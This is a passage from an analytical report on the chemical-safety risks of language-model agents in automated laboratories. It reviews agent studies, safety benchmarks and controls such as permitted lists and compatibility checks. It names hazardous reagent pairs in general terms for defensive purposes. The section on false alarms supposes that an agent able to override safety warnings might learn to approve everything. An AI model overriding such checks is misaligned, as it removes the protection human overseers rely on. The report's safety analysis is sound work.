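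*Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models* (2026) attributes some of this weakness to memorized reaction names and proposes training models on mechanisms, partly so that they can explain minor by-products. Experienced chemists already do some of this reasoning. In *Risks of AI scientists*, Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn that an agent could follow every step correctly and still generate a toxic gas that a human expert would have anticipated. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but the prediction tests make it plausible.

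A little more data on a new class can help. After training on 32 examples of each unfamiliar type, FlowER exceeded 80% accuracy on 11 of the 12. An agent trying a class for the first time may not have 32 examples, so for the first few vials a chemist would do better to assume that every leftover atom that could end up in a gas will, and to check the resulting pressure against the cap's rating. This estimate takes a few minutes and works reasonably well for by-products, but it helps much less with decompositions like the one in the caramel reactor. The company could have learned about that decomposition by testing the sugar or checking another supplier's data sheet.

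## What language-model agents have proposed, and what tests of them show

The agent that removes a Boc group in a sealed vial is hypothetical. Real agents have done far less in the laboratory, and the two best-known cases date from 2023. The other evidence consists of plans that agents wrote but nobody carried out, tests in which models answer questions about laboratory safety, and warnings from researchers who don't describe an accident. These kinds of evidence are easy to confuse. A model can overlook a hazard in a test without having proposed anything dangerous, and it might still propose an experiment after correctly naming the hazard.

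### Coscientist and its plate of chemicals

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, an agent built around GPT-4 that could search the web, read equipment manuals, run code and send programs to a robot. Its main test with real reactions was to carry out a Suzuki and a Sonogashira coupling.

The robot held a plate of stock solutions: phenylboronic acid for the Suzuki reaction, phenylacetylene for the Sonogashira, several aryl halides, two catalysts, two bases and a solvent. Coscientist looked up both reactions online, and about half of its web searches led to Wikipedia. It then picked its ingredients from the plate, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program.

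The agent made sensible choices, such as never picking the boronic acid for the Sonogashira reaction, and chemical analysis confirmed that the Suzuki and Sonogashira reactions had both made their products. Other choices varied from run to run. The agent picked bromobenzene more often for Suzuki couplings than for Sonogashira couplings, and its preferred pairing of base and catalyst also differed between the two. A chemist who had reviewed one of its plans would not necessarily have seen the combination of reagents in the next.

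That variation hardly mattered because there were so few chemicals on the plate. Coscientist could search the whole web for ideas, but the robot could use only the chemicals on the plate, and the task named both reaction classes. The compounds included DMF, and the people who filled the plate had already decided which bases it could be mixed with. These experiments therefore did not involve open-ended choice.

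People also moved the plates by hand. Boiko and colleagues write that no human decision-making was involved, which fairly describes the run but leaves out the choice of what to put on the plate.

The mistake reported in this experiment was that Coscientist used the wrong name for a command to the device that heats and shakes the plate. It then consulted the manual and corrected the program, which ran successfully. A command that doesn't exist fails at once, but a robot could carry out an instruction to mix two incompatible chemicals without any error message appearing. In a separate test at Emerald Cloud Lab, a laboratory that customers control remotely, Coscientist's code for analysing a caffeine sample also ran successfully, but an air bubble went into the instrument with the sample.

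Boiko and colleagues tried a much wider menu at the same laboratory, though only as a search exercise. They gave Coscientist a catalogue of 1,110 samples and showed that it could find the relevant ones from a name such as "acetonitrile". If an agent could combine anything in a stock of n items, someone would have n(n − 1)/2 pairs to consider. Ten items on a plate make 45 pairs, which a chemist could go through in a short meeting. The catalogue makes:

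1,110 × 1,109 / 2 = 615,495

Many of these pairs would be harmless or pointless, but nobody could find the others by reading through the list.

Boiko and colleagues also made a brief study of how someone might deliberately misuse the system.

### ChemCrow and its safety tools

*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) describes ChemCrow, an agent built by giving GPT-4 18 tools. These included a literature search, a reaction predictor, a synthesis planner and a tool that could start experiments on RoboRXN, a robotic laboratory that IBM runs over the internet. ChemCrow repeatedly writes down a proposed next step, calls a tool and reads the result.

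When a user asked for an insect repellent, ChemCrow chose DEET, planned a synthesis and ran it on a robot. It also made three thiourea catalysts. ChemCrow also worked with people to find a new compound that absorbed light most strongly at 369 nanometres. The compound it suggested absorbed most strongly at 336 nanometres.

ChemCrow could choose the target molecule, which gave it more freedom than Coscientist had with the reagents on its plate. But the four molecules it made on the robot were already known, and other software made much of the choice of reagents. IBM's planning tool proposed the route, and another algorithm turned it into steps with solvents, additives and conditions. The syntheses are therefore weak evidence of which reagents GPT-4 would have picked on its own.

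RoboRXN often rejected the first version of a procedure, with error messages such as "not enough solvent". ChemCrow then edited the procedure until the platform accepted it, and asked the user for permission to start. Bran and colleagues suggest that this ability eases concerns about laboratory safety. That seems to overstate its value, because the messages were about whether the robot could carry out the steps. Extra solvent usually makes a reaction safer, but another edit that satisfied the platform might not. Asking for permission after the edits is better than asking before them, provided that the user reads the final version.

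ChemCrow also has three safety tools. One compares a molecule's registry number with lists of chemical weapons and their precursors and stops the agent if it finds a match, which is mainly a defence against deliberate misuse. Another checks whether the PubChem database gives the molecule the official hazard class "Explosive". The third summarises the risks to the operator, the hazard labels, the environmental effects and any legal controls on the substance. If PubChem has no information on a point, GPT-4 is allowed to fill the gap but must flag that it has done so.

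Each of these tools takes one molecule at a time. A plan might use sodium hydride in DMF, a mixture that can burst a vessel. Sodium hydride's official hazard class covers the flammable gas it releases in water, and DMF's classes cover its toxicity and flammability. Neither chemical is classed as "Explosive", so both would pass the explosives check. The summary of either one might mention the danger if the database entry does, but none of the summary's four headings covers reactions with other chemicals.

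The checks for weapons and explosives start automatically only when a user requests a synthesis, and they apply to the molecule the user wants to make. An agent could also look up every ingredient, but for a reaction with six ingredients, six separate lookups would not test any of the 15 possible pairs. Bran and colleagues suggest adding expert review, which could cover the pairs if the expert sees the full list of ingredients.

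### Plans that nobody carried out

Researchers have scored many more plans than they have carried out. Boiko and colleagues asked several models how to make seven common compounds and graded the answers from 1 to 5. Every model without web access got ibuprofen wrong. GPT-4 with web access scored 5 in every trial for four of the compounds, including aspirin, and barely passed on ibuprofen. A score of 5 required a very detailed and chemically accurate procedure. The scale did not assess hazard, so a plan that called for a dangerous solvent could have scored 5.

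Bran and colleagues had chemists compare answers from ChemCrow and from GPT-4 without tools. The chemists preferred ChemCrow's, especially on harder tasks, and found that plain GPT-4's often contained made-up information. When GPT-4 graded the same answers, it scored the plain GPT-4 ones higher, apparently because they were fluent and looked complete. A model without the knowledge to write a correct plan can evidently also give a high score to an incorrect one that reads well.

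Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Crucible*, tested much newer models, including GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They gave 14 models access to 75 chemistry tools and set them 1,078 tasks, none of which involved real chemicals. GLM-5.3 had the best overall score, 0.545 out of 1. The agents often submitted chemically invalid answers even when their tools had run without errors. The study didn't include the closed flagship models of Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so other current agents may score higher.

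One group of 150 tasks comes close to testing open-ended choice of reagents. The agent sees a reaction and proposes up to ten sets of reagents, solvents and temperatures. A proposal passes if it matches the recorded chemicals in every role and is within 10 °C of the recorded temperature. This is a reasonable way to measure knowledge of the literature, but it could reward a hazardous proposal over a safer one. If the recorded recipe is sodium hydride in DMF, which is hazardous, an agent that repeats it passes, while one that proposes sodium hydride in tetrahydrofuran fails. The records can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues found thousands of reactions in their source data where software had labelled palladium, a metal, as a solvent.

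### AutoLabs and its self-checks

GPT-4 is now more than three years old, and later agents do more than the first two did. Liu and colleagues mention systems that develop a synthesis from start to finish and groups of agents that run robotic experiments together. The review *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* describes agents that evaluate a synthesis route and revise it to meet limits on cost, availability and safety. Papers on such systems tend to report whether the agent completed its task and give less detail about the mistakes it made along the way.

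*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) examines the mistakes made by the team's 2025 system, which turns a written description of an experiment into instructions for a liquid-handling robot called Big Kahuna. The user names the chemicals, so the paper tests whether the robot steps match a plan that someone might already have assessed, rather than testing open-ended choice.

The team wrote correct procedures for five experiments by hand, from a simple set of calibration samples to a timed synthesis on several plates. They then ran 20 versions of the system ten times each. Some used GPT-4o, some used o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, and some used both. The score for the steps was:

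F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 combines P, the share of the agent's steps that appear in the correct procedure, and R, the share of the correct steps that the agent included. The best version's F1 averaged about 0.87. In a 17-step procedure, a P and R of 0.87 would mean roughly two missing steps and two unnecessary ones. F1 weights every step equally, so leaving out a cooling step lowers the score as much as leaving out a shaking step.

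Panapitiya and colleagues found four recurring kinds of error: unnecessary additions of solvent, wrong volumes for diluted stocks, missing steps such as heating, stirring or capping, and wrong units. The unnecessary additions were mostly harmless, since they often split the right amount of water into several portions. The wrong volumes could be more serious. In one experiment, models without the extra reasoning treated a 1% solution as the pure chemical, which puts about a hundredth of the intended amount in the vial. The opposite mistake would put in a hundred times too much. Using o3-mini reduced the error in the amounts for this experiment by more than 80%.

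If the description didn't mention cooling the plate back to 25 °C, the agents left this step out about half the time. When another description stated the step explicitly, they almost never missed it. Agents may therefore omit steps that chemists think too obvious to write down. One of the affected experiments involves heating vials of aqueous ammonia at 60 °C overnight. Ammonia escapes much more easily from warm water than from cold, so someone who opens a vial before it has cooled could get ammonia gas in the face.

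The team also tested whether the system could catch its own errors. Guided checks, in which the model went through a list of common mistakes, improved the steps. In unguided checks, a reasoning model reviewed the whole procedure up to five times for any mistake. The unguided checks cut errors in chemical amounts by 37% for the simplest version of the system and by more than half for the others, but they also introduced more unnecessary additions of water.

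According to the trade publication R&D World, the self-checks cover units, additions, transfers between plates, timing, vial layout, the solvent specification and formatting. Chemical incompatibility is not on the list. The model might still notice a dangerous pair of chemicals during an unguided check, because it can raise any problem it sees, but readers could not tell from the published scores whether it did. R&D World also reports that the robot fully carried out only two of the five experiments.

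AutoLabs requires a person to verify the steps before the robot starts. In tests, an expert in the equipment improved the results considerably but still missed some errors. In one experiment the expert didn't notice that stirring commands were missing, and in another, that AutoLabs had assigned caps and stirring rates to the wrong plate. With only one expert, the test can't show how often this happens, but the errors are not trivial, since poor stirring led to one of the reactor accidents that ESCIS describes. Panapitiya and colleagues think such steps are easy to miss when a person is concentrating on the chemicals. An unfamiliar solvent would at least be in the part of the procedure that the expert was reading closely.

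### Questions about hazards

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests what models know about laboratory safety in biology, chemistry and physics. It contains 765 multiple-choice questions and 3,128 open questions based on 404 laboratory scenarios. The researchers tested 19 models, but did not test every model on every part.

| Part of the test | Questions | Best score | Best model |
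|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, text only | 632 | 86.55% | GPT-4o |
| Multiple choice with a picture | 133 | 84.96% | GPT-4o |
| Identifying hazards in a scenario | 1,616 | 67.85% | GPT-4o-mini |
| Predicting the result of an unsafe action | 1,512 | 85.85% | DeepSeek-R1 |

No model reached 70% on the part of the test that covers identifying hazards. The model reads a description of a laboratory and lists, for example, the most common hazards or the most likely accidents. Another model then checks how much of an expert-reviewed reference list the answer covers. In one scenario, students heated ethanol and toluene in open containers. GPT-4o listed the danger of fire several times but left out burns and the effects of breathing the vapour.

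GPT-4o-mini came first partly because it wrote longer answers, which have more chances to match the reference list. When Zhou and colleagues made all the models list the same number of hazards, GPT-4o and o3-mini overtook it. The figure of 67.85% therefore reflects thoroughness as well as knowledge. Across the models, the average was about 70% for common hazards but only 53% for problems with how people were carrying out the work, which an agent that rewrites procedures needs to be good at identifying.

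Zhou and colleagues also connected GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to ChemCrow's tools, which slightly lowered their scores on text-only multiple-choice questions and slightly raised them on the scenarios. Giving models extracts from reference documents often made their answers worse, perhaps because general safety advice distracted them from the details of the question. AutoLabs had mixed results when its developers supplied it with earlier procedures. These results are disappointing because warnings about dangerous pairs are scattered through the literature, and letting an agent search for them seems the obvious remedy. Searching for a particular pair might work better than a general search for safety advice.

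The best-known models in LabSafety Bench date from 2024 and early 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to current ones. *LABSHIELD*, a March 2026 preprint by Sun, Chi and colleagues, included models from late 2025. Its 164 tasks and 1,439 question-and-answer pairs are based on pictures of a workbench, a fume hood and a sink taken through a robot's cameras. The tasks range from harmless ones, which the robot may carry out, to ones where it should either stop and alert a person or refuse.

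In the main results, GPT-5.2 had the highest overall safety score of any model, 53.7 out of 100, compared with 87.3 for people with relevant training. It scored 76.4 on multiple-choice questions, so a multiple-choice exam alone would have made it look considerably safer. In the more dangerous scenes, GPT-5.2 underestimated the risk about 33% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro about 23%, compared with 5.5% for the people.

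Part of this gap may come from errors in reading images, since the models tended to overlook transparent glassware. That weakness would not matter to an agent that works from a written list of chemicals, but false alarms would. On average, GPT-5.2 found about 70% of the unsafe factors that the annotators had marked, but only about 42% of the factors it named were on their list. Some of the extra factors may have been reasonable, but a chemist who receives a long list of warnings about every experiment may stop reading before reaching the important one.

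Both tests ask the model about safety directly, whereas in a campaign it is usually told to raise the yield. When Sun and colleagues removed the explicit safety rules from the prompts of GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, the safety scores fell substantially, which is some evidence that this difference matters. A more relevant test would leave safety out of the prompt, give an agent a slow reaction and a free choice of solvent, and count how often it proposed a dangerous pair.

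### Accidents and the lack of a case

Bran and colleagues warn that acting on an agent's recommendations may lead to accidents, but give no example. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 explosion at GMFC Labs in Visakhapatnam, India, where static electricity ignited an ethanol pipeline. They say the causes were mainly conventional and use the case to suggest what could happen if an AI system overlooked something similar. Tang and colleagues' warning about an unexpected toxic gas is hypothetical. None of these warnings is based on an accident that began with an agent's choice of reagent.

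The six successful experiments, Coscientist's two couplings and ChemCrow's four syntheses on the robot, are too few to show that such accidents are rare. Neither paper describes an accident, but six runs without one can't rule out an accident rate of 39% at 95% confidence. Nobody thinks the rate is anywhere near that high for reactions like these, but even 100 runs without an accident couldn't rule out a rate of nearly 3%. The researchers also chose which runs to publish, and those runs involved known products or standard reactions, with people close by.

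Accident statistics might not reveal the problem either. Zhou and colleagues cite U.S. Chemical Safety Board figures for April 2020 to July 2024, which record 57 deaths, 227 serious injuries and 197 cases of substantial property damage from accidental releases. A vial that burst inside an enclosure and hurt nobody would not appear in such figures. Injury counts also omit who or what suggested the solvent, even for serious accidents.

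A chemist reporting an accident might not mention that a language model had suggested the experiment. In a survey that Zhou and colleagues cite, more than 10% of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame regularly used language models to design experiments or work out their details. If one of them followed a bad suggestion and had a small fire, the report would probably name the chemicals and the student. If the model was part of an agent connected to a robot, investigators could check the agent's log, but somebody has to keep the log and include it in the report. Laboratories could also record whether a person or a model picked the chemicals in near misses.

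## Lists of permitted chemicals

Laboratories can limit what an agent may choose without waiting for better accident records. The simplest limit is a permitted list, or whitelist, of chemicals the agent may use, with the laboratory's software blocking all others. Such a list keeps unlisted chemicals out of the vessel, but it does much less to prevent dangerous reactions between the permitted ones.

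### Permitted, banned and in stock

Software that uses a banned list accepts any chemical not on the list. ChemCrow uses lists of this kind when it compares one molecule at a time with known chemical weapons and their precursors, as Bran and colleagues describe. The choice between banning and permitting matters most for chemicals that nobody thought about, because only a permitted list keeps them out until a person has considered them. An agent with open-ended choice can name a great many such chemicals, so a permitted list is the safer default.

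Using a laboratory's stock list as the permitted list limits an agent to chemicals the laboratory has, but it doesn't ensure that the agent can use them safely. People buy chemicals for particular jobs, and the chemist who ordered a bottle may never have considered whether a robot could safely use it overnight or next to the other bottles.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in Toronto that used a laboratory's stock list more carefully. Its task was to find an oxidant that turns p-toluidine, an amine, into a dye. The agent proposed a set of tests based on the oxidants the laboratory had. Experimental chemists then reviewed the design and decided which oxidants to use before people prepared the plate.

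The Toronto system also had a list of approved methods, but these were settings for the measuring instrument. Its software blocked or deferred 12 of the agent's requests, for reasons such as a full queue or an instrument already in use. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues describe these checks as "operational rather than chemical". A reader who saw only the words "approved list" could easily assume that the system gave more protection than it did.

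### What a list can do

A list of permitted chemicals lets people prepare before the campaign starts. They can read the safety data sheets, buy suitable gloves, check the ventilation and decide whether the room needs a gas detector.

Leaving a chemical off the list also rules out every mixture that contains it. If a laboratory drops sodium azide from a list of 100 chemicals, it eliminates 99 pairs and 4,851 sets of three, including the explosive combination with dichloromethane. The laboratory then doesn't have to rely on a model or a chemist to remember that the two are dangerous together. Few safeguards work better for a chemical that is very dangerous and easy to replace.

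Software can enforce the list without relying on the agent's judgement, provided the agent cannot edit the list. *Safe-SDL* (Zhang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a framework for controlling self-driving laboratories, treats lists of allowed materials as a safeguard that does not depend on how well developers trained the model.

Each entry needs more than a name, since "hydrogen peroxide" covers both a weak antiseptic from a pharmacy and a solution strong enough to start a fire. A useful entry gives the registry number, the grade, the highest permitted concentration and the largest amount the robot may take. Someone also has to put the right bottle in the right position. Zhang, Que and colleagues say self-driving laboratories have reported incidents, including one in which a material was misidentified and incompatible reagents were combined as a result. They also mention reactions that overheated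 under conditions an AI had recommended. They give no places, dates or chemicals, so readers cannot tell whether an agent's choice of reagent caused any of these incidents.

### How many mixtures 100 chemicals make

The number of ways to choose k chemicals from a list of n is:

C(n, k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!)

For a list of 100, the number soon exceeds what anyone could review.

| Chemicals in the mixture | Combinations | Full-time work at one minute each |
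|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | About 2 weeks |
| 3 | 161,700 | About 16 months |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | About 31 years |

These figures cover only which chemicals are present. Someone adding four chemicals one at a time can do so in 24 orders. With three possible amounts of each chemical and three temperatures, each set of four allows 24 × 81 × 3 = 5,832 procedures, and the whole list allows about 23 billion.

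Most of these mixtures would be pointless, and no sensible agent would propose them. If the list had 25 chemicals for each of four roles and every experiment used one from each, there would be 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, about a tenth of the full number. Most of those would probably be harmless too, so the count does not measure danger. But a person who approves 100 names cannot have approved the mixtures, because nobody could have looked at them all.

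Adding one chemical to the list also makes possible every combination of it with the chemicals already there. For a list of 100, that means 100 new pairs, 4,950 new sets of three and 161,700 new sets of four.

### Oxyma and DIC

A review of single chemicals can miss hazards that arise when they are mixed, as with two well-regarded reagents for amide coupling. Chemists build peptides by joining amino acids through amide bonds. A reagent called DIC activates the acid end of one amino acid so that it can react with the next. Chemists usually also include an additive, partly to stop the amino acid from losing its handedness, the property that distinguishes a molecule from its mirror image.

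*Screening of N-Alkyl-Cyanoacetamido Oximes as Substitutes for N-Hydroxysuccinimide* calls two of the classic additives, HOBt and HOAt, "explosive-prone". In 2009 Subirós-Funosas and colleagues proposed replacing them with Oxyma, an additive that worked very well and had a lower risk of explosion. In 2020 Marion Erny, a chemist who studied the reaction, described DIC and Oxyma as the most widely used coupling reagents in peptide synthesis.

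A year earlier, McFarland, Buser and colleagues (2019), in *Generation of Hydrogen Cyanide from the Reaction of Oxyma*, had reported that DIC and Oxyma also react with each other and produce hydrogen cyanide, which is highly poisonous and evaporates easily. It formed at room temperature in DMF, during the normal activation of an amino acid. Gui, Adjiman and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering the Most Kinetically Influential Reaction Pathway Driving the Generation of HCN*, modelled how this happens. DIC attaches to Oxyma much as it attaches to an amino acid, and the combined molecule then closes into a ring and expels the cyanide.

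A safety reviewer who replaced HOBt with Oxyma in 2018 would have made a reasonable decision, and a permitted list from that year could well have included both Oxyma and DIC. Hydrogen cyanide, which the two can react to form, would not have been on the list, but the software would have found nothing wrong because it checked only what went into the vessel.

Chemists have since tried several ways to avoid the problem. *Minimizing HCN in DIC/Oxyma-Mediated Amide Bond-Forming Reactions* (Erny, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of other solvents and of a chemical that captures the cyanide. Gui and colleagues review that work and several alternatives from Manne and colleagues.

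| Change | Result | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Another solvent, with a chemical that captures cyanide | Does not fully prevent hydrogen cyanide | Serious concerns remain on a larger scale |
| DTBC instead of DIC | No hydrogen cyanide | Performs poorly in peptide synthesis |
| EDC instead of DIC | No hydrogen cyanide | The peptide is less pure |
| TBEC instead of DIC | Proposed as a safer choice; works as well as DIC or better | Costs more, and chemists know less about it |
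| Adding Oxyma only after DIC has activated the amino acid | Can avoid hydrogen cyanide | The amino acid is more likely to lose its handedness |

The last row uses the same chemicals in a different order, so a list of permitted chemicals would allow both procedures or neither. Whoever writes the list could exclude DIC, but a laboratory that makes peptides might then have to accept a less pure product or a reagent with a shorter safety record. They could instead keep the pair and require ventilation that can handle the gas. Either way, someone has to decide about the combination, and a list of single chemicals has no place to record that decision.

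### The study of 167 incidents

American regulators relied on lists of hazardous chemicals long before language models were connected to robots. When the U.S. Chemical Safety Board published *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* in 2002, the main process-safety rule of OSHA, the workplace-safety regulator, listed 137 highly hazardous chemicals, only 38 of which were considered highly reactive. OSHA had chosen these 38 using National Fire Protection Association ratings, which run from 0 for a normally stable chemical to 4 for one that can readily explode at ordinary temperatures and pressures.

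The Board checked this approach against the 167 serious incidents in its study. Forty-eight of them were fatal, killing 108 people (*On First Anniversary of Investigation, Board Releases Data*). About 60% of the incidents involved chemicals that the fire association had not rated or had rated 0. Only 10% involved chemicals rated 3 or 4. A permitted list that excluded only chemicals rated 3 or 4 would therefore have allowed the chemicals involved in about nine out of ten of these incidents.

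The fire association designed the ratings for emergency crews, who need to know how unstable a chemical is by itself or with water. The ratings do not cover how a chemical reacts with other chemicals. The Board attributed 36% of the incidents, or about 60, to incompatible chemicals. It concluded that lists were "an inadequate approach" to regulating reactive hazards and that regulators and companies should consider combinations of chemicals and the conditions of each process.

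This criticism applies only partly to a permitted list. OSHA's list imposes duties on companies that use the named chemicals, so omitting a chemical reduces protection, whereas an agent can't use a chemical omitted from a permitted list. But anyone who writes either list by considering one chemical at a time will miss the hazards of combining them, and the incidents in the study suggest that this is a large omission.

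The Board recommended that OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency extend their rules to cover dangerous combinations. A year later, neither had decided whether to do so, according to EHS Today's *Reactive Hazards* (2003). EHS Today's *Reactive Chemical Hazards* reports that a spokesperson for the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, had welcomed the Board's preference for performance-based rules over a specific list of reactive chemicals.

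The Board also found that more than 90% of the incidents involved hazards already described in public literature. Computer tools for finding such hazards existed, but the companies it surveyed generally didn't use them. A laboratory could have its software run one of these tools automatically before every experiment. The 90% figure probably overstates how many accidents this would have prevented, because the investigators knew which chemicals to look up, while a planner has to find the one important warning among all the chemicals it is considering.

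### A table of pairs

A list of permitted chemicals does not show which ones are hazardous together. The usual fix is a compatibility matrix, a table with a row and a column for each chemical, in which each cell records what may happen if the two chemicals come into contact. A laboratory with 100 chemicals could assess all 4,950 pairs by hand, but if an agent suggested a chemical outside the table, someone would have to assess it against all 100.

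The Chemical Reactivity Worksheet, a free program from the American agency NOAA, reduces the work by sorting chemicals into reactive groups. A group contains chemicals that tend to react in similar ways because they share some feature, such as a carboxylic acid group or a strong tendency to oxidize other substances. Many chemicals belong to more than one group. The program stores an expected outcome for each pair of groups and uses it to predict what two particular chemicals will do:

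result(A, B) = the worst of M(g, h)

Here g is any group containing A, h is any group containing B, and M(g, h) is the stored outcome. If A belongs to two groups and B to three, the program checks six outcomes. It then marks the pair as compatible, incompatible or in need of caution, and gives reasons such as heat, fire or toxic gas.

A table of 60 groups would need only 1,830 cells, including those for two members of the same group, however many chemicals it covered. This suits open-ended choice, because if an agent proposes an unfamiliar chemical, a chemist can assign it to groups from its structure and immediately get a first prediction. However, every member of a group gets the same prediction, although some are much more reactive than others.

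Records of particular reactions can supply some of the detail. NOAA's *Chemical Datasheet* pages list a chemical's reactive groups alongside written warnings. One page warns of a violent reaction with acetaldehyde and has a section on absorbents that may be unsafe for cleaning up a spill. Few people would think to include a spill absorbent in an experiment's list of ingredients.

The Chemical Safety Library is an open collection of warnings about hazardous reactions, which chemists can add to when something goes wrong. The Pistoia Alliance, a not-for-profit association, runs it with CAS, the chemical information service. The library can include a reaction that a group-based table could miss, like the one between Oxyma and DIC, but only once somebody has reported it.

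*Chemical Safety Library* (Durbin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a student project to add entries without waiting for accidents. The students collected descriptions of reactivity from PubChem, kept the sentences that contained hazard words, and extracted the chemicals named in them to produce a list of warnings that people could enter by hand. To decide which chemicals to enter first, they ranked them by how often words such as "explosive" and "flammable" occurred in the descriptions. This is reasonable for a student project, but it measures how people have written about a chemical, so two reagents with unremarkable descriptions would rank near the bottom even if they were dangerous together. The project looked for reactions between two or more reagents, and the students left those with three or more as a next step.

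### Putting the rules into laboratory software

*Safe-SDL* treats compatibility as one of many conditions that software must check before a robot acts. It describes the state of the laboratory as x, which includes temperatures, pressures and the location of every material. The permitted states are:

C = { x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i }

Each cᵢ expresses one limit. For a maximum temperature of 60 °C, c would be the temperature minus 60, which is zero or less as long as the limit holds. Zhang, Que and colleagues call the limits on chemical compatibility the "Knowledge Boundary" but do not write one out. A simple version for chemicals i and j in the same vessel could be:

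aᵢ × aⱼ × Mᵢⱼ ≤ 0

In this rule, a is the amount of each chemical, and M is 1 for an incompatible pair and 0 for any other pair. The condition holds only if M is 0 or at least one of the two chemicals is absent.

A rule that forbids combining two chemicals prohibits even trace amounts. That is sensible for palladium in concentrated hydrogen peroxide, where traces of metal can be hazardous, but it would be wrong for thionyl chloride, which chemists routinely combine with a few drops of DMF. A better rule would need a threshold for each pair, and somebody would have to determine it.

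In *Safe-SDL*, Zhang, Que and colleagues describe an agent that plans to add a catalyst all at once. A simulation predicts that the temperature will reach 300 °C, so the software blocks the plan and the agent switches to slow addition. Checking the ingredients would not have been enough, because both plans use the same ones. They present this as a real case but do not name the reaction or give measurements. They also acknowledge that accurate heat predictions depend on knowing the reaction well and that new reactions need more cautious limits. The paper contains no compatibility matrix and no test of one, so it is better evidence of how to organize such checks than of how many dangerous mixtures they would catch.

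*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's VERID, which is closer to a working system. VERID keeps a virtual copy of the laboratory that records which liquid is in each well and its volume. Before the robot moves, the software simulates the agent's plan and checks it against limits on movement and volume and against rules on chemical compatibility.

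The simulation caught a real mistake when an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips, spanning at least 72.0 mm, into a trough 71.2 mm long. The chemical rules had no comparable test, because all three case studies used only dyes and water. These rules may also be harder to get right, because the incompatibility of two chemicals can't be reduced to a single measurement like the length of a trough.

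Laboratories could also use specialized safety agents. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues suggest connecting their system to one called El Agente Seguro, which could assess a campaign's hazards before a person approves its limits. A language model could consider amounts and temperatures that a table leaves out, but it could also miss hazards that a table would catch every time, so a laboratory would be better off using both.

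### Third ingredients, old bottles and waste

A table of pairs can miss a danger that needs three ingredients. Chemists store palladium on carbon, a common catalyst, in ordinary bottles, handle methanol in air every day, and mix the two under nitrogen without trouble. But adding the catalyst to methanol in air can ignite the vapour, and lists of reagents leave out air. For 60 groups, a table of every set of three would need 37,820 cells, about 20 times as many as the table of pairs, and chemists have far less information to put in it.

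A laboratory can write separate rules for known hazards, such as requiring the robot to replace the air with nitrogen before it adds a particular catalyst. These rules can't cover unknown hazards, which human chemists also face.

A bottle's contents can also change while its label stays the same. Peroxides can build up in an open bottle of tetrahydrofuran or diethyl ether and may explode when someone evaporates the solvent. A matrix entry for tetrahydrofuran describes the fresh solvent, so it may understate the danger of a bottle that has been open for a year. Laboratories write the opening date on the bottle and test or discard the solvent after a set time. Software could remove the bottle from the permitted list when that time is up.

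Waste needs its own check, because it brings together chemicals from experiments that were each acceptable. The direct arylation menu has 12 ligands, 4 bases and 4 solvents. Every experiment uses one of each, so the number of different pairs that can meet in a reaction vial is:

12 × 4 + 12 × 4 + 4 × 4 = 112

If the robot empties every vial into one waste bottle, any two of the 20 chemicals can mix, which makes 190 possible pairs. Of these, 78 occur only in the waste, so a program that checks each experiment separately would miss them.

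Two bases or two ligands in a waste bottle will rarely cause trouble, but two oxidants can. The Toronto plate tested potassium permanganate, hydrogen peroxide, ammonium persulfate and hypochlorite (the active ingredient of bleach) in separate wells. Hypochlorite can form toxic chloramines with ammonium salts, and permanganate makes hydrogen peroxide give off oxygen. The whole plate held less than 6 mL of liquid, so an accident with its waste would probably have been minor, but a laboratory that ran such plates every day could fill a large bottle. A virtual copy of the laboratory like VERID's could help if it tracked the waste bottle and checked each addition.

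The Chemical Safety Board's figures also support considering hazards outside the reaction itself. Reaction vessels made up 25% of the equipment involved in its 167 incidents, while storage and other process equipment made up more than 65%. These proportions may differ in laboratories, which store far less material than industrial plants.

### False alarms

Chemists choose many reagents because they react with each other. An oxidation needs an oxidant and something to oxidize, and an amide coupling needs DIC to react with an acid. A group-based table would very likely mark strong oxidants as incompatible with amines. That would have ruled out the whole experiment on the Toronto plate, including potassium permanganate, which gave the most dye. The next-best oxidants gave about 8% as much.

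Oxyma and DIC present the same difficulty. DIC reacts with Oxyma in much the same way as it reacts with the amino acid, so a rule based only on functional groups and broad enough to cover this problem might also have forbidden the coupling reaction.

*Safe-SDL* proposes measuring the false positive rate, the share of safe operations that the software wrongly flags. A rate that sounds low can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of the 4,950 pairs are dangerous, and that a check finds 95 of them but also flags 10% of the safe pairs:

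0.10 × 4,850 = 485

95 / (95 + 485) ≈ 0.16

Only about one warning in six would be correct. After a few days of mostly false warnings, a chemist might start approving everything, and an agent that could override the warnings might learn to do the same.

Giving the software more than two ways to respond to a pair of chemicals would help. It could refuse the worst pairs, such as azide with dichloromethane, and send doubtful ones to a chemist. Li and colleagues list human approval before high-risk actions among the safety checks available for agents, and a warning from the matrix would be a suitable trigger. If the chemist approves the pair, the laboratory can record an exception so that the software doesn't flag it again in every round.

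The exception has to be narrow. Chemists who approved permanganate with p-toluidine in 0.2 mL of liquid have not approved it with every amine or at the scale of a litre. The record should therefore include the intended reaction, solvent, amounts, temperature and order of addition. An entry that detailed is close to an approval of a single reaction.

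## Restriction to approved reaction types

A chemist who approves a whole reaction can judge its chemicals together instead of one at a time. But the agent's freedom depends heavily on what counts as an approved reaction. It might be a named class, such as amide coupling, or a reaction template, which is a machine-readable pattern of the bonds that a reaction makes and breaks. Or it might be a validated procedure, a recipe that someone has run and assessed and that also fixes the reagents, order of addition, temperature and scale.

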